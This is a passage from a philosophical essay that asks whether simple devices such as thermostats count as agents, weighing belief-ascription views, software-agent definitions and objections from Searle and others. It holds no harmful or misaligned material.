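In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguishes whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful, two questions that the lectern reply conflates. He considers the ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. An ascription can therefore be legitimate even if an engineer has no use for it.

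McCarthy's example is an on/off thermostat that switches at one degree above or below the set temperature. He gives it only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs.

McCarthy doubts that a single formula can define belief for every machine, and instead offers criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and should change sensibly as new observations come in. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets account for the behaviour equally well, the smaller is better. McCarthy says that this rule gives no beliefs to stones, since they don't change or behave. A falling stone changes its position, though, so one also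 has to say that falling isn't behaviour. Complexity is not one of the criteria. McCarthy points out that a car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

McCarthy chose the thermostat even though people can understand it perfectly well without beliefs. Its simplicity makes it easy to see what the ascription involves, and he admits that he also meant to provoke people who thought that such talk was just sloppy. (The philosopher John Searle duly objected that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs cannot explain what is special about minds.)

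Ascribing beliefs to thermostats has a modest practical benefit. The same three beliefs apply to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because that would help a person repair it. The behavioural definitions couldn't describe the disconnected heater in this way.

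When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. These questions suggested what to check, but neither thermostat was mistaken. A valve had stuck. Ascribing beliefs helps more with an operating system that shares one computer among many users. If the system refuses to run someone's program, a repairer can ask whether it believes that the user's quota is exhausted, and can often find out while knowing little about the system's inner workings.

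The weak point is the claim that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. If we say that a person believes the room is too cold, we suggest that she may put on a sweater, complain or check the window. A thermostat does none of these things. McCarthy says that it needn't understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the observer's language. That seems right, but then the ascription expresses much less about a thermostat than about a person.

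### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett also acknowledges that a thermostat has no concept of a room or of cold, so it is too much to say it believes "the room is too cold." He suggests replacing the words with blanks, so that it believes only that the A is too F or too G. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and output, so nothing inside it determines that its states are about temperature.

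Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat more ways to find out about the temperature: an eye that can recognize huddled, shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. Next he has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition connects its internal states more to one another and to the house, so the same device could do fewer other jobs. One could no longer attach it to a train and expect it to work. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is workable in practice, although others always remain possible in principle, and Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

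Humans are at the far end of the same process. One can easily move a simple thermostat into quite different surroundings without it detecting a difference. Doing this to a person would require something like a duplicate Earth, accurate down to the scuff marks on a neighbour's shoes. Dennett finds no "magic moment" between the thermostat and the human at which real representation begins. He adds that the differences of degree are so large that one learns very little about how a person works inside by understanding a thermostat.

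The thought experiment gives a plausible account of how a state comes to be about one thing rather than another, but it is less clear that it measures agency. A thermostat given the eye, the ear and the knowledge of geography, but no new actions, would have much richer beliefs and could still only turn the heater on or off. Most of the added agency seems to come from buying fuel and checking the windows, which give the thermostat new ways to reach its goal when the old one fails.

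A replaceable sensor doesn't always mean that a system has a poor grasp of what it measures. In some old thermostats, the strip that bends with temperature also closes the switch, so the sensor is most of the device and one can't simply replace it with a water gauge. These thermostats are harder to adapt to another task than electronic ones, but nobody would say they have a better grasp of temperature.

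### What is real and what is up to the observer

Dennett describes himself as a mild realist about beliefs. He thinks that talk of beliefs picks out real patterns in behaviour, but he doesn't claim that each belief is a separate item that investigators might one day find in the head.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots to explain what makes a pattern real. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Beliefs and desires compress behaviour in a similar way. They make it easy to predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at him, which would be practically impossible to predict by tracing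 the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

A thermostat passes this test. A minute-by-minute record of its heater over one day has 1,440 entries, and "it wants the room at 65°F", together with the weather and a few facts about the house, can replace nearly all of them. But the ordinary switching rule can replace just as many. The lectern's record, which repeats "still here" 1,440 times, compresses even better. A description that is shorter than the full list shows that the data have some pattern, but not that the pattern is one of beliefs. To show that, one would have to compare the belief description with its best rival. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition of this sort, that concepts such as belief are legitimate only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

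Observers have some freedom on Dennett's account. They may choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. They may also prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions to a complicated one with few. Sometimes they can choose between conflicting interpretations. Suppose Brown and Jones each ascribe beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They mostly agree, but they sometimes predict different actions, and each is right about equally often. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, even when they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. This differs greatly from his 1971 position, on which the predictor's strategies helped to settle whether there was an intentional system at all.

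### Stich's criticism

The philosopher Stephen Stich accepted much of this but objected to its reliance on ideal rationality and its lack of any commitment about what goes on inside a believer. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) reprints an essay he wrote in the early 1980s.

People, unlike ideally rational systems, don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, she assumes that he isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is cheating her. Stich argues that Dennett's theory rules out this explanation, because a perfectly rational believer doesn't make mistakes in arithmetic. It also can't describe an astronaut who forgets to allow for an asteroid he can see through the window.

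Dennett sometimes suggested that creatures mostly believe what they ought to, because natural selection has shaped them to do so. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which are not always true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

In passages that Stich quotes, Dennett replies that people also rely on what they have learned about one another's habits and weaknesses, but that they add this knowledge to a framework that assumes rationality. He refuses to build an allowance for error into the framework, comparing this to adding a chess rule that permits a few illegal moves per game. Stich thinks people need no ideal of rationality because they measure others against themselves. On his view, they easily understand the kinds of mistakes they also make, and fail to understand others only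 when the irrationality is unfamiliar.

This matters less for a thermostat, which does no arithmetic and can only break down. But Stich also doubts that there is any general theory of what a system ought to believe, and that doubt does affect the thermostat. He finds it unclear, for example, whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or just that there is food there. The same problem arises for the thermostat, since McCarthy gives it three beliefs and denies it any about whether the heat is on, while Dennett at first grants it about half a dozen, including one about whether the boiler is on. If the procedure gives no definite answer for a device this simple, it is hard to be confident that it gives one for a frog.

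Stich's other objection builds on a concession Dennett made in a 1980 reply to him. Dennett allowed that some imaginable discoveries would upset our view of who is a believer and a moral agent, such as the discovery that some apparent people are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. But the puppets' behaviour would be exactly as predictable as before, so if predictability is all there is to being a believer, the discovery should make no difference. Stich concludes that the concept of belief that matters for moral agency must include something about how behaviour is produced.

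Dennett can reply that his theory always took internal organization into account. In *True Believers* he argues that anything as versatile as a human must have a very intricate internal organization, and he expects that brains will turn out to contain some version of a language of thought. In *Real Patterns* he also argues that beliefs affect what people do. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York come to believe that lunch is free. These are reasonable answers to the charge that beliefs are mere calculating devices, but they don't deal with the puppets. A puppet's behaviour also has an intricate cause, which is disqualified only because it belongs to somebody else.

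## Definitions of software agents

In the 1990s, many computer scientists began to describe their programs as agents, and colleagues asked them how an agent differed from any other program. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "What is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "What is intelligence?" embarrasses artificial intelligence researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings didn't think the lack of an agreed definition was necessarily a problem, but they warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term if nobody discussed its meaning.

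The definitions from this period differ most over trivial programs, so it helps to try them on three of these as well as on the thermostat:

- A payroll program reads the hours people worked, calculates their pay and stops until someone runs it again next month.
- A spelling checker goes through a finished document when the writer asks it to and lists the words it doesn't recognize. Another version runs while she types and corrects each word as it appears.
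- A mail notifier runs in the background, checks the mailbox every minute or so, and shows a flag on the screen while there is unread mail.

### Anything that senses and acts

The broadest definition comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which about 200 colleges and universities were using in 1995. They define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors, which later editions call actuators.

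The textbook's chapter *Intelligent Agents* illustrates this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise, it moves to the other square. The cleaner is what Russell and Norvig call a simple reflex agent, which chooses each action based only on what it currently perceives.

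The thermostat, another common example of a simple reflex agent, fits that class only if it has no switching band. A thermostat with a band also needs a small memory, which puts it in the textbook's slightly more advanced class of reflex agents with an internal state.

Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, then taking input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent on this definition. A pocket calculator is therefore an agent. The textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* even gives the wind and rain that erode a landscape as examples of agents. By that standard, it would be hard to exclude a falling stone, since it changes the ground it hits.

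Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent can be this broad because most of their requirements apply only to rational agents. A rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome it can expect, given what it has perceived. Their subject is how to design agents that do this well, so it does not matter to their work if a payroll program technically counts as an agent.

### Four properties of a software agent

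In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1994) considered defining an agent as something that acts autonomously and rationally. They took autonomy to mean operating without direct human intervention, and rationality to mean maximizing some measure of performance. They rejected the definition because even a transistor, which is little more than an electronic switch, would meet it.

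They also found action hard to define. When Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, he could be said to have pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed the Archduke or started the First World War, and all of these seem to describe the same event. The same problem arises with a thermostat, which can be said to have closed a switch, started the furnace or warmed the room, though only the last of these sounds like pursuing a goal.

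The computer scientist Yoav Shoham observed that people in artificial intelligence often reserve "agent" for high-level systems, which represent things in symbols and perhaps reason logically. This usage would exclude transistors and thermostats. Wooldridge and Jennings rejected the usage because it would also exclude Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without any such reasoning.

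Their 1995 paper instead lists four properties that computer scientists usually have in mind when they call a system an agent:

- Autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent-communication language.
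- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it doesn't only respond to its environment, but also takes the initiative in pursuit of its goals.

The thermostat is clearly reactive. It is also fairly autonomous, since it runs all night unattended, although the householder controls the set temperature. It has no communication language unless one counts the wire to the furnace, and everything it does is a response to the temperature. It therefore fails the test, partly because it lacks social ability. But a castaway with nobody to talk to is still an agent in the philosopher's sense. Adding a radio so that the thermostat can exchange messages with other devices would give it social ability, yet it is hard to see why this should bring it any closer to being an agent in that sense.

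The payroll program doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't respond to changes as they happen. Franklin and Graesser ask what we should say if it had a graphical interface and a primitive communication language. Presumably it would still fail on reactivity. The mail notifier comes closer, since it runs by itself, responds promptly when mail arrives and communicates with the mail server in a fixed format. Whether it takes the initiative is less clear, because it shows the flag without being asked, but only when a message has come in. A spelling checker that runs while someone types is a similar case.

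The four properties describe how people use the word "agent" for computer systems, so they don't apply to bacteria or humans. In later lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list the thermostat under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents", with the delegated goal of maintaining the room temperature and two actions, heat on and heat off. The same heading covers software demons, which are background programs such as the mail notifier. They thus count the thermostat as an agent but label it uninteresting, instead of using the four properties or a stricter definition to exclude it.

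### Shoham's light switch

Many researchers in artificial intelligence also use "agent" in a stronger sense, for a computer system that they describe or build using concepts such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This sense is close to Dennett's intentional stance and has the same trouble excluding simple devices. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Shoham, who says it is perfectly coherent to treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent. In his description, the switch can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes that we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it.

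This description fits everything a working light switch does, whereas Dennett's description of the lectern fails as soon as someone pushes the lectern. Still, as Shoham puts it, the description of the switch "does not buy us anything", because we already understand the mechanism well enough to say more simply that current flows only when the switch is in one of its two positions.

Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This definition excludes the light switch, and it excludes the thermostat for anyone who knows the switching rule. Whether it excludes the payroll program is less clear. The programmer can explain the program without referring to beliefs, but an underpaid employee may find it helpful to say that the program thinks she works part-time.

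It therefore matters whether "simplest" means simplest for a particular person or simplest overall. They seem to mean the first, since they note that even someone with a complete technical description of a computer wouldn't use that description to explain why a menu appears when a user clicks on an icon. If so, whether something is an agent may depend on how much its observer knows and what she wants to explain, a result Dennett tried to avoid.

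### Outputs that affect later inputs

To distinguish agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser go through ten existing definitions and repeatedly ask whether a payroll program would meet them. Pattie Maes required a complex and changing environment, but they find it unclear whether this helps to make the distinction. IBM required "some degree of independence or autonomy", and they wonder whether a payroll program would qualify if it started itself on a certain day of the month. Another definition required action in the real world, which excludes all software.

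Their own definition of an autonomous agent has the following parts:

- It is situated in an environment and is part of it.
- It senses this environment and acts on it over time.
- It does so in pursuit of its own agenda.
- Its actions affect what it senses in the future.

"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) adds to earlier definitions the requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. By this definition, a payroll program isn't an agent, because what it prints this month would not normally change what it reads next month. It also fails the requirement to act over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. The paper excludes the ordinary spelling checker for the same reasons, but says that one that corrected words as the writer typed might well be an agent, although it performs the same task.

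The thermostat meets every condition. It turns on the heater, which warms the room, and the sensor then registers a higher temperature. Franklin and Graesser accept this with some amusement, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They place the thermostat at the low end of the scale, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure". They say a bacterium meets the conditions too.

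Franklin and Graesser didn't add a condition to exclude the thermostat because they wanted to define the broadest class of agents and leave it to others to define narrower ones by adding properties such as learning or mobility. Mathematicians do the same when they define a very general kind of space and then prove most of their theorems about special kinds. Franklin and Graesser admit that their general class is probably too large to be useful by itself. On this approach, counting the thermostat as an agent is not a problem, because nothing of interest is supposed to follow from being an agent.

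The requirement of an "own agenda" doesn't exclude the thermostat either, because Franklin and Graesser allow goals that another agent designed into the system. But the word "own" then excludes little, since the payroll program also has a purpose that its designer gave it.

The clause about later inputs becomes less precise when a program's effects pass through people. The mail notifier shows a flag, the user sees it and reads her mail, and at the next check the notifier finds no unread messages. Its output has affected its later input through her. If that counts, the payroll program may satisfy the clause as well. If it underpays someone in March, she complains, and the April data contain a correction. Generous overtime pay may also lead people to work longer hours. Franklin and Graesser say only that a payroll program's output would not "normally" have such effects, and in a large firm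 some of them probably occur every month.

Just before the definition, they remark that an agent does not need anything else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. This remark could exclude these cases, since a flag on a screen achieves nothing unless somebody looks at it. But it would also exclude Julia, a program that chatted with players of online text games, which they list as a software agent.

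The requirement to act over time is also a matter of degree. An electronic thermostat may read its sensor once a minute and do nothing in between. A payroll program that starts itself once a month does the same thing at longer intervals. If the thermostat still counts as acting over time despite its pauses, it is hard to say how long a pause would disqualify a program.

Franklin and Graesser hold that a system is an agent only in relation to an environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, a thermostat whose wire to the heater has been cut is not an agent until someone repairs the wire, because it can no longer affect the temperature it measures. This differs slightly from the conclusion under the feedback definition, which is that the thermostat no longer behaves purposefully. But Franklin and Graesser's definition is no better at describing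 a thermostat that still has its goal and is failing to reach it.

On the other test cases, the definition mostly agrees with the feedback criterion. The stone senses nothing, and the calculator's answers don't normally affect which keys someone presses next, although people sometimes type a result back in. A chess program and a frozen policy that plays go both make moves that affect the positions they later receive. The definition doesn't require learning, so being frozen doesn't exclude the go policy.

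Under this definition, one program can also contain several agents. Sumpy, which Franklin helped to build, maintained the files on a Unix computer. One part of it moved through the file system, another compressed files, a third made backups and a fourth put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Each part could sense and act on its own, so Franklin and Graesser count each as an agent and Sumpy as both an agent and a system of agents. The part that compresses files is about as simple as a thermostat, and an ordinary office computer contains dozens of agents under this definition.

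| Case | Senses and acts | Four properties | Affects its later inputs, over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Not an agent: no communication language, no initiative | Agent |
| Payroll program | Agent | Not an agent: doesn't respond to changes | Not an agent, if effects through people don't count |
| Spelling checker, on request | Agent | Not an agent: waits for the writer | Not an agent |
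| Spelling checker, while typing | Agent | Unclear: may lack initiative | Probably an agent |
| Mail notifier | Agent | Unclear: may lack initiative | Agent only if effects through the user count |

### "Agent" as an engineer's tool

Russell and Norvig write in *Intelligent Agents* that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and is not meant to divide the world into agents and non-agents, which is an answer to anyone who finds these results absurd. They give the example of a pocket calculator. One can describe it as an agent that chooses to display 4 when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but this does little to help anyone understand calculators.

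Engineers use other words in this way. In thermodynamics, for example, one can draw a boundary around anything and call what is inside it a system. Nobody objects to calling a cup of tea a system, because the word only indicates how someone is going to analyse it. If "agent" works like this, the over-attribution argument doesn't apply, because it starts from the premise that some condition is sufficient for agency. Russell and Norvig claim only that sensing and acting are sufficient for a certain kind of analysis.

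Saying that "agent" is only a way of looking at things is a fair defence of a textbook, but it doesn't help an inclusive theory of agency. Someone who argues that the standard conception is false because a bacterium is an agent is making a claim about bacteria. She can't then use this reply to explain away the thermostat, because defenders of the standard conception could use it to explain away the bacterium. To use it consistently, she would have to give up her argument against the standard conception or explain how being an agent can depend on a way of looking at things and still be real. Floridi and Sanders, among others, have tried to work out such a view.

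Even engineers sometimes treat "agent" as more than a tool for analysis. Franklin and Graesser approvingly quote Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is such a tool, and add that concepts about the real world have fuzzy edges. They still offer a definition, which they claim distinguishes agents from mere programs. Their readers wanted to know which programs count as agents, and a notion that applies to every program can't be used to answer that question.

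The reply also leaves open when it is useful to describe a system as an agent. If the description adds nothing for a calculator but a lot for a chess program, some difference between the two must explain why. What that difference is may be a better question than whether the thermostat is "really" an agent, but answering it requires a way to compare descriptions.

### Recent attempts to narrow the word

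Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the breadth of the word has become a practical problem. One paper used "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that made medical decisions, while another at the same conference used it for systems that learned to play hide and seek by trial and error. Tests for agents measure different things because their designers assume different definitions, and policymakers may rely on a definition that researchers no longer use.

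Bent proposes three minimum requirements for a system to count as an agent. It must change its environment in meaningful, lasting and measurable ways. It must pursue goals by planning in several steps, and adapt these goals to circumstances instead of optimizing a fixed target. It must also keep a representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions and influences what it does.

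Bent doesn't discuss a plain thermostat, but the definition implies that it isn't an agent. A thermostat has a measurable effect on a room, and one with a switching band has a tiny memory, but its target is fixed and it doesn't plan. The payroll program changes people's bank balances and may keep a running total for the year, but it isn't an agent either, because it doesn't plan. The same is true of the spelling checker and the mail notifier.

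The planning requirement also excludes systems that many people would want to count as agents. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, doesn't search ahead and keeps no record from one position to the next. It therefore fails two of the three requirements, although it comes from reinforcement learning, where "agent" is the standard term for the system that learns. A bacterium would presumably fail too. Bent can set the bacterium aside because the proposal concerns artificial systems and deliberately avoids the philosophical word "agency", but that reasoning doesn't apply to the policy network, which is artificial.

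Bent's examples don't always fit the requirements. A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent even though it cannot improve with experience. Yet Bent says that expert systems, which apply rules that human specialists supplied, fall below the minimum partly because they don't learn. Learning isn't one of the three requirements. It is one of five dimensions on which Bent proposes to score systems that have already met the minimum, along with environmental interaction, goal complexity, autonomy and coherence over time. (Dung proposes a set of dimensions for agency itself.)

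Bent's proposal is meant to help researchers communicate, and Bent expects them to adopt it only as far as it proves useful. Bent doesn't claim to have discovered what agents are, so excluding the thermostat is a decision about vocabulary. It may be a good decision, but it gives no independent reason to think that a thermostat lacks agency.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, describes agency as a way in which a system organizes its behaviour over time. It requires five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and what it calls affective-conative inference, which means weighing what matters in the present situation, and why, in light of the system's commitments. This inference doesn't require feelings. A system may have the elements to different degrees, but it is not an agent if it lacks any of them entirely.

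The paper gives the example of a personal assistant that simultaneously receives a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and a health alert because its user hasn't moved for hours. It should raise the warning immediately, wait for a pause to mention the health alert, and summarize the messages later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first. No fixed ranking of the three sources would be right in both situations.

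This is why the paper doesn't count a thermostat as an agent of any kind. A thermostat has a sensor and feedback, and one could call its set temperature a simple form of intent. But feedback only explains how a system pursues a target once it has one, and a thermostat never has to decide which of several targets matters now. The mail notifier fails for a similar reason, since it treats every message alike, and the payroll program follows its rules whatever else is going on. The paper doesn't exclude these systems for having derived goals. It holds that an agent can even be autonomous when its goals came from outside, as long as nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization to act on that person's behalf.

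The argument depends mostly on the distinction between applying a rule and weighing what matters, which is less sharp than it looks. Suppose a thermostat has a comfort setting and a frost limit, and gives up the comfort setting when electricity is expensive but never lets the pipes freeze. It chooses between two targets according to circumstances, though by a rule that fits on one line. A more sophisticated assistant also computes its priorities from its inputs, but by a much longer procedure. The paper counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an autonomous agent, though its only aim is to win. If evaluating positions is enough to count as weighing what matters, the paper needs to explain why comparing 63°F with 65°F does not also count, to a very small degree.

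### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), think that most of these definitions are wrong to treat agency purely as a property of an individual system. They compare six definitions from the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, and Franklin and Graesser, and five of the six treat agency this way. The partial exception is the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who thought that agents might, for example, be expected to return favours.

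Timaite and Castelle prefer an account from linguistic anthropology that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is how far someone controls and plans their behaviour and anticipates other people's reactions. Accountability covers whether others praise or blame them for that behaviour, and what they have a right or a duty to do. Nobody can be accountable alone, so Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is a status people give one another in particular social and legal settings, rather than a quantity inside a system that engineers can increase.

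If agency requires accountability, thermostats aren't agents, whatever is inside them. A householder whose house is cold may call the installer, but she doesn't expect the thermostat to justify itself. When a payroll program underpays someone, the employer has to answer for it. But a bacterium isn't answerable to anyone either, and neither is a baby who reaches for a rattle. An account that makes accountability essential therefore attributes too little agency in much the same cases as the standard conception does.

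Timaite and Castelle also have some difficulty keeping individual properties out of their account. They suggest asking users whether they would blame or praise an AI agent for its actions, and remark that blame would seem strange because the models of the time could not learn continually. But whether a model can learn from blame is a property of that model. People seem to hold some things accountable and not others partly because of what those things can do.

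They worry that companies will escape blame through "agency washing", persuading the public that their products act for themselves. A firm that wants to blame its payroll program for unpaid wages has a motive to call it an agent, whether or not the program's outputs affect its later inputs.

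## What the over-attribution objection claims

A critic may object for several reasons when a theory counts thermostats as agents. She may find the claim plainly false. She may think that the word "agent" is no longer useful if it covers both her and her thermostat, or that the thermostat only does what its owner wants. Or she may worry about the consequences, such as a firm blaming its payroll program for unpaid wages. People often treat these objections as one, but each depends on a different premise, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

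### An appeal to ordinary judgement

The simplest version of the objection treats the thermostat as a counterexample. It assumes that thermostats aren't agents and that people can know this without a theory of agency. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) makes this argument about belief, in response to McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has three beliefs. Searle says he will assert his answer without arguing for it. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false.

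Searle asks readers to think for a minute about what it would take for a thermostat, a piece of metal on the wall, to have real beliefs, which might be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. The exercise is effective, but it mostly brings human beliefs to mind. Searle accepts that dogs have mental states, yet dogmatic beliefs are almost as hard to imagine in a dog as nervous ones are in a thermostat.

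Searle's assertion that thermostats have no beliefs rules them out as agents only if agents must have beliefs, and inclusive theories don't require this. Someone who thinks that a bacterium acts without believing anything can agree with all that Searle says about thermostats and still count them as agents. His assertion is a direct problem only for those who, like Dennett, rely on ascribing beliefs.

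Searle also rejects the reply that the thermostat has a very small amount of what people have. He says he understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and he insists that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, just as he understands no Chinese. But ordinary judgement probably cannot distinguish nothing from very little, since people say there is nothing in the fridge when it contains half a lemon.

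Asking people whether a thermostat is an agent may also reveal more about the word than about the concept. Young children often deny that people are animals, yet they expect both to breathe, eat and feel pain. The philosopher Helen Steward uses this example to argue that studying a concept requires looking at how people treat things as well as what they call them. In her view, people treat an agent as something that has a body and a point of view, is the source of its own movements, and can be called "he" or "she". Hardly anyone treats a thermostat this way, which is better evidence that it falls outside the ordinary concept of an agent than a survey about the word would be.

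### Triangles that fight

People also see agents where there are none. *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes like a door. The shapes were cardboard cutouts, moved slightly between exposures. Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

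They asked one group of 34 people to write down what happened in the film. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, mostly people, though in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

Heider and Simmel told another group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people and answer ten questions, so the fact that they all saw people proves nothing. Their agreement about the details is more striking. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or to escape the fight. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman.

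The remaining 44 women watched the film backwards, with similar instructions and fewer questions. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a prisoner whose executioner had come for him, and another saw parents arguing over a child.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone believed the triangles were agents. Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight" when they listed the scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The women who saw a chase were also responding to a real purpose, although it belonged to the people moving the cardboard. The tendency itself seems secure, and Varrier and Finn (2026) call the observation highly robust. Using adjustable animations of this kind, Varrier (2025) found that the point at which someone begins to see a social interaction is stable for that person but differs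 between people. If agency judgements vary in the same way, they are a poor guide to borderline cases.

Wong thinks the film illustrates the main problem with judging agency by behaviour, which is that people attribute it too readily. This supports the objection, since a criterion based on appearances may count cardboard triangles as agents. But it also weakens the appeal to ordinary judgement. Everyone saw the shapes pushing the door rather than the door pushing the shapes. Heider and Simmel's explanation was that the shapes moved by themselves elsewhere in the film, while the door never did.

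A thermostat hangs on a wall and doesn't visibly move, so it gives people none of these cues. Suppose someone put its switching rule into a toy car that drove into the sun when it got too cool and into the shade when it got too warm. Many people would probably say that the car liked to be warm. If being able to drive around doesn't make something an agent, they are wrong about either the car or the thermostat.

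The objector can reply that people keep their judgement about thermostats after reflection, whereas the women would presumably have agreed, if asked, that cardboard can't be angry. Considered judgements do deserve more weight than first impressions, and this one is widespread enough that a defender of an inclusive theory should explain why counting thermostats as agents seems absurd. But it can't settle the matter alone, because people's considered judgements about a bacterium or a chess program depend heavily on what they already think agency requires.

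### Loss of contrast

Searle's remarks about thermostats are part of a larger argument against the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the right inputs and outputs, with a program in between, are enough for understanding, his stomach may understand things too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

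Searle argues that if thermostats have beliefs in exactly the same sense as our spouses and children do, then the mind is everywhere, and a theory of mind has failed to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

This objection depends on both the judgement that thermostats lack beliefs and the premise that a theory of mind should explain the difference between people and thermostats. The corresponding premise about agency is that a theory of agency should explain what people have that thermostats lack. A theory could fail to do this even if there were nothing wrong with calling a thermostat an agent.

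In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misunderstood him, and that he didn't think telephones, light switches and calculators had beliefs. He argued that one should ascribe beliefs to a system only where this is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, one can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compared the thermostat to 0 and 1, which a number system should include even though nobody would need one just to count sets with no members or a single member.

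McCarthy is right that counting thermostats doesn't mean counting everything. The feedback criterion, for example, excludes the falling stone and the ordinary calculator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much broader sense of agency, in which one thing acts on another whenever it causes a change in it. Agency in that sense is virtually everywhere, so the contrast between agents and non-agents is lost. Most inclusive theories keep that contrast and only draw the line in an unusual place. They can still distinguish between kinds of agents, just as biologists can distinguish people from moss while calling both living things.

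But biologists can also say a great deal about how people differ from moss. A defender who accepts that thermostats are agents needs a comparable way to distinguish them from people, such as a scale of agency or an account of further kinds of agent. McCarthy's analogy explains why a theory should include the simplest case, but it too doesn't explain how the harder cases differ from it.

It would not satisfy Searle to make agency relative to a frame. He insists that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone who liked could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. (The complaint that talk of a thermostat's goal is idle, because the switching rule already explains what it does, is a separate one.)

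### A goal that belongs to somebody else

Another objector may not mind that the thermostat is simple, but may object that the goal belongs to the householder, who wanted the room at 65°F and uses the thermostat to get it. This objection assumes that an agent must have goals of its own and that derived goals don't qualify. Searle holds a similar view about mental states. He thinks people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of human purposes, which makes it natural to describe them as if they had minds. He considers this only a metaphor that implies nothing about minds.

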